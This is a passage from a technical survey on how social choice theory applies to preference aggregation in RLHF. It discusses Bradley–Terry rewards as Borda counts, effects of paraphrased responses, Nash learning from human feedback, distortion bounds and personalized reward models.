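The 2.24% figure is useful evidence that Pareto violations happen with real embeddings and real voters but are uncommon. The comparison between methods is less informative because the main results count violations on the same preferences that the programs used to choose the weights, so they measure fit and not performance on new responses. With 768 weights and only three independent reward gaps for each group of four statements, a method that directly targets the order of each pair has a good chance of getting most pairs right. Bradley–Terry also has to match how often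 each statement wins, and among five voters many majorities may be only three to two. A developer would want to know which reward better predicts new groups' preferences, and whether the policies trained on the two rewards differ.

### Borda counts over sampled responses

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed that when annotators differ, unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation, which sets actual wins equal to predicted wins, from Zermelo in 1929 through several rediscoveries, all of which assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues had already stated the equivalence with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. The 2024 paper brought this equivalence into RLHF, where it replaced the view that a reward estimates one shared utility.

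Halpern and colleagues prove a slightly more general version than the one for equal counts. In their version, the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from some distribution, so frequently drawn responses appear in more comparisons than rare ones. Bradley–Terry still gives a Borda order, but each response's score is its average win rate against opponents, weighted by how often the developer draws them.

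The rewards depend on which responses the language model happened to produce. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, a beats both b and c 60% of the time, and b beats c 10 times out of 11. With equal weights, b comes first. If we add two paraphrases of b that people can't tell apart from it, a's win rates add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and b's to 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.91 = 2.31, so a moves ahead although nobody's opinion has changed. This can happen without anyone choosing the alternatives deliberately, because language models write many versions of the same answer.

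Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other in the dataset. The three versions of b then split roughly the weight that b had alone, which restores the original order. The method requires a measure of distance between responses, and the rewards now depend on which measure is chosen.

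Many developers replace the annotators' individual answers with the majority verdict before fitting, a preprocessing step that looks like noise removal. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland's. Each response is then scored by the number of majority contests it wins instead of its total wins, and unrestricted rewards satisfy PMC. As with Duchi and colleagues' aggregated loss, the gaps between rewards no longer reflect the size of the majorities.

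### From von Neumann winners to Nash learning

The von Neumann winner, the lottery that Dudík and colleagues brought to dueling bandits in 2015, carried over to alignment almost unchanged. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a model of how often people prefer one response to another. It looks for a policy whose responses are preferred to those of any other policy at least half the time, on average. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, this policy is the von Neumann winner.

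Listing every response is impossible, so developers approach the equilibrium by self-play, training the policy against responses from its own earlier versions. One of Dudík and colleagues' algorithms had similarly run two copies of a learner against each other. Practical versions also penalize the policy for moving far from the original language model, which ensures that the equilibrium is unique.

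Nash learning without this penalty, like the lottery, always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists, while Bradley–Terry may not. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change its outcome, though it can change Borda's. Near-copies can still change the lottery.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared Bradley–Terry rewards with Nash learning by distortion. Suppose every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and her answers follow Bradley–Terry, so that the odds of her choosing an option with utility 1 over one with utility 0 are e^η. A policy's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility this policy achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that the worst-case distortion of Bradley–Terry rewards without a penalty grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².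 For Nash learning it is about η/2 when η is large, and no method that gets one comparison from each annotator can do better.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some groups. In the earlier example, 60% of the group have utilities 2, 0 and −2 for a, b and c, and the other 40% have −2, 2 and 0. Bradley–Terry ranks b first, while Nash learning always produces a, the majority's choice. Bradley–Terry does better here because b has the higher average utility. If a's utility to the majority were 20 instead of 2, Nash learning would do better.

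Halpern and colleagues show that even with two responses, groups with different average utilities can give identical win rates unless F is linear. With one comparison per person, a group in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Asking each person two questions is enough to tell such groups apart under certain conditions, provided the dataset records which answers came from the same person. The datasets in the 2020 theory don't record this.

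### Individual models after virtual democracy

Annotators rarely rank every response, so Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a weight vector to each annotator's comparisons, using it to derive a full ranking, and then applying a voting rule to all the annotators' rankings. They cite the Moral Machine and food donation systems as precedents.

The combination can be vulnerable to prediction errors. Kahng and colleagues had already proved that under Copeland's rule, and every other PMC rule, these errors can reverse narrow majorities however many people vote. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto is the same as Copeland's rule where the features allow every ranking. Ge and colleagues also mention estimating the majorities and unanimous preferences directly by sampling, which avoids errors in the individual models but requires many annotators to judge the same pairs.

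Most annotators answer too few questions to fit a separate model for each person. Moral Machine visitors, for example, answered 14 comparisons each. The methods that Halpern and colleagues survey therefore share information between people. Some sort annotators into groups and fit a reward function to each group. Others describe each person by a few numbers that a handful of answers can determine. A third approach fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices reproduce the observed win rates, without assigning anyone to a group.

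These proposals usually don't end in a vote, because a language model can give different answers to different people, while a self-driving car has to do one thing and a food donation goes to one recipient. A developer with several reward functions can show a user several responses, choose the policy that fits the user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random each time. Picking at random resembles a method that Feffer and colleagues considered for self-driving cars, in which choosing a random voter gave each group its proportional share. Halpern and colleagues find it particularly valuable for creative work, where it keeps a model from repeating the same few high-reward responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make proportionality the aim of their axiomatic proposal, which is to learn preferences in proportion to the share of the population that holds them.

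Language models that adapt to each user may also reinforce what that user already believes, a problem the food charity didn't have because it had to reach a common decision. Some researchers have called for limits on personalization, but someone has to set those limits for all users, and people will disagree about them too.
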